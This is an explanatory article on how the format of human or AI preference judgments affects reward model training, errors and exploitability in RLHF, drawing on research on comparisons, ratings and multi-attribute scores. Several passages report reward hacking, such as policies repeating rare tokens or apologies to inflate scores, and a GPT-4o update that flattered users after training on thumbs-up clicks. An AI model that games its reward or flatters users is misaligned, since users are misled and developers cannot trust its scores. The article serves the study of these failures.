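# How the format of preference elicitation shapes reward model errors and exploitability

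## From human judgments to a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that stands in for human approval. Developers train it on judgments from people or other AI models about how good a language model's responses are, then use its scores to improve the language model. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has been a standard part of building chatbots since InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. It is useful when nobody can write a formula for a good answer. For example, a program cannot easily check whether an explanation is clear.

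An annotator is the person or AI model that gives a judgment, and a language model in that role is called an LLM judge. The elicitation format is the form of the question the annotator answers. It may ask for a score for one response, a choice between two, an ordering of several, a written account of faults, or a completed checklist. Developers choose the format before they have any data, and it limits what a reward model can learn from that data. It also affects which mistakes the reward model makes and which of those mistakes a language model can exploit.

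### One pair of answers in several formats

Suppose a user asks who wrote *Frankenstein* and when it first appeared. Response A is "Mary Shelley, 1818", which is correct. Response B is four confident paragraphs about Shelley and her novel, but it gives the year as 1831, the date of a revised edition. Three annotators judge the pair.

| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Choice when forced |
|---|---|---|---|
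| Annotator 1 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Annotator 2 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Annotator 3 | 4 | 4 | B |
| Together | mean 4.0 | mean 3.33 | 2 to 1 for A |

A rating is a score for a single response on a fixed scale, here from 1 to 5. Ratings record how good annotators think each response is, so they show that these annotators find both answers passable. They also depend on how strict each annotator is. Annotator 2 scores everything about two points lower than annotator 1, so if only annotator 2 had rated A and only annotator 1 had rated B, B would have won by 4 to 3. Annotator 3 leans towards B, but this preference does not appear in the ratings.

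In a comparison, an annotator chooses the better of two responses to one prompt. Differences in strictness no longer matter, because each annotator holds A and B to the same private standard, and the choice reveals annotator 3's leaning. But a comparison doesn't record how good the responses are or how much better one is than the other. The vote would still be 2 to 1 if all three annotators thought both responses were dreadful. It would also be 2 to 1 if annotator 1 had given B a rating of 1 instead of 4, even though that would widen the gap in mean ratings from 0.67 to 1.67. If the interface allowed ties, annotator 3 would probably declare a tie, which would hide the leaning again. A graded comparison recovers some of the information about the size of the difference by asking how much better the chosen response is.

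Other formats collect more information. In a multi-attribute rating, the annotator scores several qualities separately, so B might get 2 for correctness and 5 for detail. A ranking orders three or more responses. If response C is "Mary Shelley, early in the nineteenth century", an annotator who ranks the responses A, C, B makes three comparisons and places B below an answer that gives no exact year. A critique describes in writing what is good or bad about a response, such as "B gives 1831, but the first edition came out in 1818." Of all these formats, only the critique states what the error is. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, usually weighted, that the annotator marks as met or not met. One criterion could be "Gives the year as 1818", if someone thought to include it beforehand.

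### Two training losses

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers then train the whole network to minimize a loss, which measures how poorly the model fits the human judgments. The losses they can use depend on the format of those judgments.

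For comparisons the usual choice rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the reward. Writing $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single comparison is

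$$L_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

In the example, let $m$ be the margin by which A's reward exceeds B's. The two votes for A contribute $-\log\sigma(m)$ each and the vote for B contributes $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The total is smallest where $\sigma(m) = 2/3$, which gives $m = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. (The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea from pairs to full rankings.)

For ratings, developers can train a regression reward model, which predicts the rating $s$ directly and pays for the square of its error:

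$$L_{reg} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

The mean minimises squared error, so the best fit gives A a reward of 4.0 and B a reward of 3.33. The gap of 0.67 is close to the Bradley-Terry margin of 0.69 only by coincidence. The gap is in points on a five-point scale and the margin is in log-odds, so using a ten-point scale would change the gap but not the margin.

Each loss leaves some property of the rewards undetermined. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 0.69 and 0 fit the votes exactly as well as rewards of 100.69 and 100. More generally, the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states that adding the same constant to all scores leaves every probability unchanged. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so this constant can differ between prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength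 of preferences, adds that rewards are meaningfully comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect. This doesn't matter to a developer who wants the best of several answers to one prompt, but it does when scores are compared across prompts. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes a way of selecting training data that pools the responses to all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, the comparisons by themselves do not determine which prompts' responses should be kept. Unanimous votes also leave the difference between rewards undetermined. If all three annotators had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, without limit, and the network's other data and the length of training would determine the final margin.

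The regression loss determines both the level of the rewards and the gap between them, but it treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, and a 4 from annotator 1 as equal to a 4 from annotator 2. It also does not determine how often people would pick response A over response B.

Three votes on one pair is also more than most datasets have. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that annotators typically compare each response only once, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, whereas the chatbot leaderboard they use as a contrast had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. With so few comparisons per response, a reward model can learn a margin like ln 2 only by pooling pairs that the network represents similarly. Sun and colleagues also give a set of assumptions that yields the Bradley-Terry formula: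 each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows the same logistic distribution whatever the responses are. The last assumption fails if annotators in general share annotator 3's preference for length.

### Optimising a policy against the scores

The policy is the model that developers train or select to score highly on the reward model. The simplest method is best-of-n: sample n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{ref}$:

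$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the starting policy's, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. The rescaling cancels any constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt.

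Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and the reward margin is ln 2. With $\beta = 1$, the optimised policy produces A twice as often as B. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces A $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as often, which turns a split vote into near certainty. If annotator 2 had been tired and chosen B, the policy optimised with $\beta = 0.1$ would give the wrong date 1,024 times for every correct one.

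Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. It often results in over-optimisation, where true quality first rises and then falls as the policy is optimised for higher reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, linked over-optimisation to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but that reward no longer reflects what users want.

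### Four kinds of error

More labels in the same format reliably fix only one kind of reward model error, label noise. This is random error in judgments caused by, for example, misclicks, fatigue, or arbitrary choices between two responses that hardly differ. Label noise averages out over many votes. The estimated share of annotators who prefer response A has a standard error of about 27 percentage points with three votes, and less than 3 with 300.

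Systematic bias points the same way across judgments, so it does not average out. If 60 annotators in every 100 chose B because it is long and sounds confident, the Bradley-Terry margin would settle at 0.41 in favour of B, and more labels would only make that wrong estimate more precise. In one case from April 2025, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to GPT-4o's training, and the resulting update endorsed almost anything users told it, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9*. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. Presumably people click thumbs-up on responses that agree with them, so a larger sample of clicks would have shown the same bias.

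The format also leaves out some information, even when annotators make no mistakes. Response A is both correct and short, so "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the shorter answer" explain its two votes equally well, and a reward model that learns the wrong rule will still fit the data. A critique could separate the two rules. Votes on a different pair that includes a long correct answer would also help, but even a thousand more votes on the same pair would not. Comparisons also don't record whether the winner was any good. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the textbook, that the chosen answer is often just the less bad option.

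Wrong extrapolation is error on responses unlike the training data. For example, annotators may have judged answers of one to four paragraphs, while the policy, after some optimisation, writes forty. The reward model still returns a score. Lambert gives the example of policies that repeat rare tokens (fragments of words). No annotator approved of such text, but the policies produce it because some quirk of reward model training raises its score.

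Researchers sometimes sort the errors by stage of training instead. Lambert, following a 2023 talk by John Schulman, separates approximation error (the reward model cannot fit the preferences), estimation error (the reward model overfits its sample) and optimisation error (the policy trains too hard against the reward model). This division is useful for tuning a training run, but it does little to explain the effects of elicitation formats, which act earlier by changing what the labels contain.

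### Why average accuracy does not measure exploitability

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some mistakes matter more than others under optimisation. For example, a reward model might score 99 responses in 100 correctly but give the hundredth, a bad one, a score above all the others. A single sampled response has a 1% chance of being one of these bad responses. The chance that best-of-100 selects one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%, and for best-of-500 it is above 99%. If the hundredth response is instead a good one with a score far too low, the average error can be exactly the same, but best-of-n simply selects another good response.

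So the damage comes mainly from scores that are too high, and selecting responses for high scores also selects for these errors. Liu and colleagues add that changes in the policy make this worse, since after optimisation it may mostly produce responses that were rare or absent when annotators gave their judgments. The reward model may be accurate on the old responses but not on the new ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports an example in which a reward model had come to give high scores to responses that contained apologies, and the policy produced more and more of them until the training run collapsed.

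Some reward model errors are harmless, and a few help training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified form of reinforcement learning and proved that errors on responses the starting policy almost never produces have a negligible effect over a limited stretch of training. This somewhat reduces the worry about wrong extrapolation, at least early in training, though a long or aggressive run can still reach responses that were once improbable. They also proved that scoring a mediocre response too low can speed up learning, because the policy might otherwise get stuck on that response. They then built accuracy measures that account for how harmful each error is. These usually predicted the quality of the trained language model better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward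 models for robots, cites work from 2025 that similarly concludes that a low prediction error need not mean a small loss after optimisation.

### Formats in use in 2025 and 2026

Human annotators are mostly asked to compare responses. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps any ratings separately. The interfaces often collect more than that. Anthropic's early work collected eight-point graded comparisons but reduced them to binary labels for training, and Arena, the public chatbot leaderboard, lets users declare a tie. Many chat products ask only for a thumbs up or down on one response. Written critiques are little used because they are harder to collect. The largest recent open sets of human preferences for language models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Outsiders can check these practices only in part, since Lambert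 knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose makers have released all their human preference data and described how they collected it.

AI annotators are much cheaper than human ones. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert puts a human preference label at $1 to $10 or more per prompt and an AI label at under a cent, and says AI feedback has become the default. He repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. If that is right, switching to AI annotators reduces noise, which more data could average out, but adds bias, which more data does not remove. LLM judges work in most of the same formats as human annotators. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method from 2022, a model chose between two responses using written principles. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains AI ratings, which later users turned into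 comparisons by pairing the top-rated response with a lower-rated one. Rubrics have spread since late 2024, and a language model often writes a separate list of criteria for each prompt. Leading laboratories still pay for human comparisons and guard them closely, and the mix of human and AI labels behind their current models is not public.

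## The case for pairwise comparisons

Developers who ask human annotators for comparisons mostly do so because people seem to compare more consistently than they score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave this as their main reason in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human judgments of video clips, and found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each one or two seconds long. In under an hour, the researchers made 900 comparisons, enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

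Christiano and colleagues did not report how much more consistent the comparisons were. When they tested the two formats, they computed the labels from the true reward, so neither format contained any human error. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale that a network had trouble predicting them. In the Atari games, where clipping had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. The robot result suggests that comparisons can make a reward model easier to train, but it doesn't show that people compare more reliably than they rate. It also matters less for ratings on a fixed scale from 1 to 5.

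### Thurstone's law

The theory behind comparisons is ninety years older. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. He inferred that the perceived quality of, say, a handwriting specimen fluctuates around a most common value $S$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. An observer who compares two specimens picks whichever seems better at that moment. Suppose specimen 1 wins a share $p$ of the comparisons, and $x$ is the point on the standard normal curve where $\Phi(x) = p$. Then

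$$S_1 - S_2 = x\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations within a single judgment. In the simplest case $r$ is zero, both standard deviations are 1, and the gap is $1.414x$. If two thirds of annotators prefer the short answer about *Frankenstein*, $x$ is 0.43 and that answer is 0.61 units better. The Bradley-Terry model follows the same reasoning with a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

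Thurstone's law lets a researcher build a numerical scale from choices alone, although the zero point is arbitrary. Thurstone did not measure whether choices are more reliable than scores, but his discussion of $r$, the correlation between fluctuations in how an observer perceives the two specimens, gives a reason to expect that they are. An observer in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both specimens, which makes $r$ positive. The fluctuations then partly cancel in the comparison, and the observer picks the better specimen more often. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. He thought this effect was slight for complex material such as handwriting. Irrelevant features can also sway side-by-side choices.

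### Why an annotator's strictness cancels

The same reasoning applies to differences between annotators. Write the rating that annotator $j$ gives response $i$ as

$$s_{ij} = q_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of the response, $b_j$ is the annotator's offset (positive for a lenient annotator, negative for a strict one) and $e_{ij}$ is noise. If annotator 1 rates A and annotator 2 rates B, the difference between their ratings is

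$$s_{A1} - s_{B2} = (q_A - q_B) + (b_1 - b_2) + (e_{A1} - e_{B2})$$

If annotator 1 judges both, $b_1$ appears twice with opposite signs and drops out.

Suppose annotators' offsets have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, and A is truly better than B by 0.5. If different annotators rate A and B, the difference between the ratings has a variance of $2(0.64 + 0.36) = 2$, so the ratings put the pair in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-0.5/\sqrt{2})$, about 36%. If one annotator rates both, the variance falls to $2 \times 0.36 = 0.72$ and the error rate to about 28%. Thurstone's formula also gives 0.72, since each rating has a total standard deviation of 1 and the shared offset makes $r$ equal to 0.64.

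If developers assign annotators at random, offsets are a form of label noise, and more ratings will average them out. But this is expensive, because it takes six annotators, three for each response, to bring the variance down to 0.67, slightly below the variance when one annotator judges both responses.

However, two ratings by one annotator have the same advantage. Subtracting one from the other removes the offset and also keeps the size of the gap, which a comparison discards. So the derivation supports having the same person judge both responses, in either format. Comparisons need some further advantage to be the better format. An annotator's offset may drift between ratings, for example after a run of bad responses, whereas a comparison captures both judgments at the same moment. People may also make less noisy judgments when they compare, or notice differences too small to change a whole-number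 rating.

### Are comparisons less noisy than converted ratings?

Comparisons that people make directly may be more accurate than comparisons computed from their ratings, because people may not compare by first scoring each item and then subtracting. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) made this point in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* in response to a general argument that comparisons can never be better than ratings. That argument relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that converting ratings into comparisons adds no information. But it assumes that the computed comparisons are as accurate as direct ones.

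To test this, they ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers per task and randomly gave each worker either the rating version or the comparison version. They then converted each worker's ratings into comparisons between consecutive items, counting a tie as half an error. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published revised figures:

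| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, converted ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
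| Quality of product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for them "error" means the rate at which workers disagreed. Direct comparisons had less error in six of the seven tasks. Each converted comparison used two ratings by the same worker, which cancels any constant offset in that worker's ratings, so the difference must come from something else, such as extra noise in scoring. Comparisons had the smallest advantage in the spelling task and did worse than ratings in the tagline task. These two tasks most resemble judging a chatbot's writing. In the 2014 version, comparisons had less error in all seven tasks, and the gap for city distances was much larger (17% against 46%). The times are for whole tasks. If the pairs did not overlap, workers making comparisons gave only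 half as many answers, so a single comparison was not necessarily faster than a single rating.

Lower noise alone doesn't make comparisons better than ratings, because each comparison yields only one bit. Shah and colleagues calculated how accurately each format can recover the underlying qualities of $d$ items from $n$ judgments. With ratings that have a noise variance of $\sigma_c^2$, the smallest achievable worst-case error per item is $\sigma_c^2 d/n$. With comparisons that have a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, it lies between $b_\ell\sigma^2 d/n$ and $b_u\sigma^2 d/n$, where $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ depend on the noise and on how widely the qualities range. Comparisons are certain to be better when $b_u\sigma^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and ratings when $b_\ell\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2$. Neither condition depends on $d$ or $n$, so collecting more data doesn't change which format is better.

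These bounds leave a wide range of cases undecided. With the constants in the 2014 paper, $b_u$ is at least 80, so the guarantee for comparisons applies only if the standard deviation of the noise in ratings is at least about nine times that in comparisons. In practice a much smaller difference can be enough. When Shah and colleagues estimated the true answers from five workers per format, comparisons gave about half the squared error of ratings for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat lower error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Ratings were slightly better for spelling (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. The model for the ratings did not account for each worker's tendency to rate high or low, which probably disadvantaged them. Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few judgments in both formats on questions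 with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing a format.

### Coarse scales and unknown thresholds

Ratings can also lose information even when nobody makes a mistake. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies users who agree completely on the order of $n$ items but differ in strictness. Each item has a score between 0 and 1, and each user gives a thumbs-up to every item that scores above a personal threshold, which the platform does not know. A user rates two items differently only if the threshold lies between their scores. If two items score 0.70 and 0.72 and thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one user in 50 will rate them differently. In the *Frankenstein* example, annotator 3 leaned towards the long answer but gave both answers a 4 because no threshold lay between them.

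Villemaud and colleagues proved that the number of users needed for a near-perfect ranking of $n$ items grows as $n^2$, whereas sorting by comparisons takes on the order of $n \log n$ judgments. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 users against about 660 comparisons. A perfect ranking would take infinitely many users on average, because some pair of items is too likely to be extremely close. Finer scales help only in proportion to their number of thresholds, so a five-point scale, which has four, reduces the required number of users by a factor of four.

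The result matters most for fine distinctions. On the order of $n \log n$ ratings are enough to place each item within a fixed number of ranks of its true position. The contrast with sorting also assumes that people can correctly order any two items, however close. Someone who cannot reliably tell 0.70 from 0.72 will make errors in comparisons too, so the theoretical advantage of comparisons is largest for close items, where this assumption is least plausible. Villemaud and colleagues note that other work has found ratings on continuous scales can outperform comparisons.

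### A matched test with painting experts

To measure the effect of the format itself, researchers need the same people to both rate and compare the same items. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* for PPAINT, a dataset of judgments on 150 Chinese paintings. The paintings fall into three categories of 50, and a different group of five experts judged each category. Each expert rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, then compared 612 pairs on the same five qualities, with ties allowed. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

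The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Some experts also rated more strictly than others. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, even though they could consult reference paintings for each score level.

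Comparisons had an obvious advantage because there were twelve times as many of them as ratings. Zhao and colleagues therefore converted each expert's ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs and measured agreement judgment by judgment. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted ratings. As in the Mechanical Turk experiments, the conversion removes constant differences in strictness between experts, so comparisons again had an advantage that those differences don't explain. Part of this advantage may come from the coarse rating scale, on which many paintings receive the same rating. As a second control, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of experts. The ranking from a single expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons, compared with 0.791 for ratings.

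Neither control equalises the effort spent on the two tasks. The experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 on ratings, and Zhao and colleagues did not test what another 100 hours of rating would have achieved. The experts also always rated the paintings first, so they already knew them when they made the comparisons, although they had a two-day break in between.

Even with so many comparisons, the researchers needed the ratings. The comparisons ranked the paintings within each category, but on a scale with arbitrary units that did not carry over to other categories. Zhao and colleagues therefore picked a few paintings from each category on whose ratings the experts agreed most closely, and used them as anchors at levels 2, 3 and 4. They computed scores from the comparisons using two statistical methods. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point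 scale with anchors, and by 0.282 without them. Reward models trained only on comparisons within each prompt also produce scores on a scale that does not carry over from one prompt to another.

### Weaker evidence from text

PPAINT concerns images, which an expert can view side by side, but two long answers are harder to hold in mind at once. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) provides some evidence from short texts. Its eight participants agreed more and worked faster when comparing image captions than when rating them.

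*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller benefit among professional translators. The same three translators judged each text in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and only said which of the two was better and whether it was much better. The table shows their agreement about which translation was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

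| | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked separately | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choice between two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Errors marked side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Choosing the better translation produced barely more agreement than marking errors in each one separately. Agreement rose most when translators marked errors while seeing both translations, so part of the benefit credited to comparison may come from seeing the other response. Song and colleagues suggest that translators who only choose have to weigh accuracy against style in their heads, and do so inconsistently. But choosing was about a third cheaper than marking errors separately, which may matter more to a developer than a small difference in agreement. All the agreement figures are low, partly because the researchers deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality.

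### Near-equal pairs and pairs of bad responses

Any comparison is harder when the options are similar in quality. Thurstone noted in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931) that when one specimen is only slightly better, only a slight majority will favour it. In the offset model above, if the true gap is 0.05 instead of 0.5, a single annotator picks the worse response 48% of the time, and it would take about 1,200 votes for the majority to be right with 95% probability. Picking the worse of two near-equal responses does little harm by itself, but the usual training label is the same for an arbitrary choice as for an obvious one. If most annotators settle close calls by a shared habit, such as choosing the longer answer, the result is systematic bias instead of noise.

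A tie option avoids forcing a choice. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or say that they could not compare the clips, in which case the pair was discarded. But annotators differ in how readily they declare a tie. Among the PPAINT experts, the share of ties ranged from zero to 26%, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. Allowing ties therefore brings back some of the variation in personal standards that comparisons are supposed to remove. Experts also do not always repeat their own judgments. When Zhao and colleagues showed them the same pair again, they gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the expert.

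An ordinary tie still doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators judged 100 pairs of reasoning attempts with separate options for "both equally good" and "both equally bad". They chose "both equally bad" for 18 to 30 of the pairs. The sample appears to have been balanced across the four possible answers, so this range doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary data. But a forced choice would still have produced a winner for each of those pairs.

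## The case for ratings and for recording how much better

Advocates of ratings argue that a comparison discards much of what an annotator knows. Annotators can usually tell roughly how good each response is, which of its qualities are good or bad, and how much the difference between the two responses matters. These kinds of information are useful for different things, and a format that collects one may miss the others.

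### Absolute quality

Developers need to know absolute quality whenever they compare responses to different prompts. For example, they may want to find the prompts on which a model does badly, or reject every response to a prompt because none is good enough. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that Bradley-Terry scores cannot be compared across prompts, but the scores of a regression reward model trained on ratings can.

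The absolute level of the ratings matters less for optimising a policy, because it cancels out. The scale also has to mean the same thing whoever applies it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve LLM judges scored 977 Brazilian practice exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, yet all twelve correlated about equally well with those scores (0.47 to 0.56). Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. Shifting each judge's scores to match the human average on 100 essays reduced the typical error only from 191 to 160 points, because the judges also disagreed with the human scores about particular essays.

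### One score for each quality

For HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, annotators rated two responses to each of 10,681 prompts on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each attribute on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. Each annotator rated both responses in turn, so that a much better response would get a much higher score. The ratings are therefore partly comparative.

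Wang and colleagues then gave the reward model five outputs instead of one and trained them all by squared error. Writing $s_k$ for the rating on attribute $k$ and $r_k$ for the matching output, the loss on one response is

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \big(r_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2$$

Optimising a policy still requires a single number, so the last step is a weighted sum, $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$. Wang and colleagues used weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence, and ignored complexity and verbosity.

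The weights can decide which response wins. Suppose the two answers about *Frankenstein* get these ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Correctness | Detail | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, right date) | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| B (long, wrong date) | 2 | 5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

The order flips when the weight on correctness falls below 4/7, or about 0.57. A developer who finds that a policy has become long-winded can change the weights and retrain the policy on the same data, without having anyone judge the answers again. With an overall comparison, each annotator applies their own weights, which the developer can't see or change.

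The ratings don't determine the weights, so someone still has to choose them. Wang and colleagues used comparisons for this, choosing the weights that best separated preferred from rejected responses on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Another option is to ask users what they care about. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this on data from 1,396 people who said how much various attributes mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. People who prioritised an attribute favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they didn't favour responses that scored higher on text-based measures of it. Their priorities also didn't predict how much length affected their ratings.

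A weighted sum also lets a high score on one quality make up for failure on another. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) raise this problem in *Tournesol*, a paper on a platform where people judge which videos should be widely recommended. They observe that a reasonably reliable video seems vastly better than a misleading one, but an extremely reliable video doesn't seem vastly better than a reasonably reliable one. A single weight on reliability can't express both judgments.

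Good ratings also take a lot of work to collect. In HelpSteer2, agreement between annotators on helpfulness, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, began at 0.47. It reached 0.79 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and dropped responses on which annotators disagreed widely. The team discarded about half of all annotations, so the final figure partly reflects the removal of disagreement. Agreement on coherence was still only 0.43.

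### The halo effect

Separate scores are useful only if annotators judge the qualities separately. The halo effect, the tendency for an overall impression to influence judgments of individual attributes, can prevent this. For example, an annotator who likes response B's confident tone may give it extra points for correctness without checking the date. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the halo effect to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920.

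The correlations in public datasets are high enough to raise the suspicion. Wang and colleagues report how strongly each attribute correlated with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and in its predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023):

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.94 means the correctness ratings account for 89% of the variance in helpfulness, so a developer learns little more from both outputs than from one. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 between pairs of attributes in UltraFeedback's AI ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which describes the ratings that Chen and colleagues later analysed, also reports that fluency, factuality and helpfulness are strongly related.

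High correlations can arise without a halo, because an answer with the wrong date is less helpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness came to matter more in HelpSteer2 because stronger models had made nearly all the responses coherent. The low correlation for verbosity also counts against a halo across every attribute, although verbosity is more a description of a response than a judgment of its quality.

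To separate halo from real overlap, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to estimate the score each essay should get on each of five competencies, then measured how strongly the remaining errors correlated. The judges' raw scores on different competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79. The errors correlated at 0.26 on average, so much of the raw correlation probably reflected real overlap. When Sunkavalli compared the judges with two trained human raters on the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human. But the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. The halo estimates for the same human raters were between 0 and 0.26 when they were analysed alone and between 0.36 and 0.59 when they were analysed together with the judges.

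Sunkavalli also tested a remedy, scoring each competency in a separate call to the model, which takes five calls instead of one. This cut the median correlation between errors from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheap judges, and five of the six improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses a separate call for each criterion by default for the same reason. With human annotators, the equivalent would be to have different people rate different attributes, which would multiply the amount of reading.

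A developer also cannot assume that training will improve two highly correlated attributes together. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* describes policies trained on two objectives at once with UltraFeedback data, in which the ratings are highly correlated. Every policy scored lower on truthfulness than the model it started from, although length and repetition in the generated text distorted those scores.

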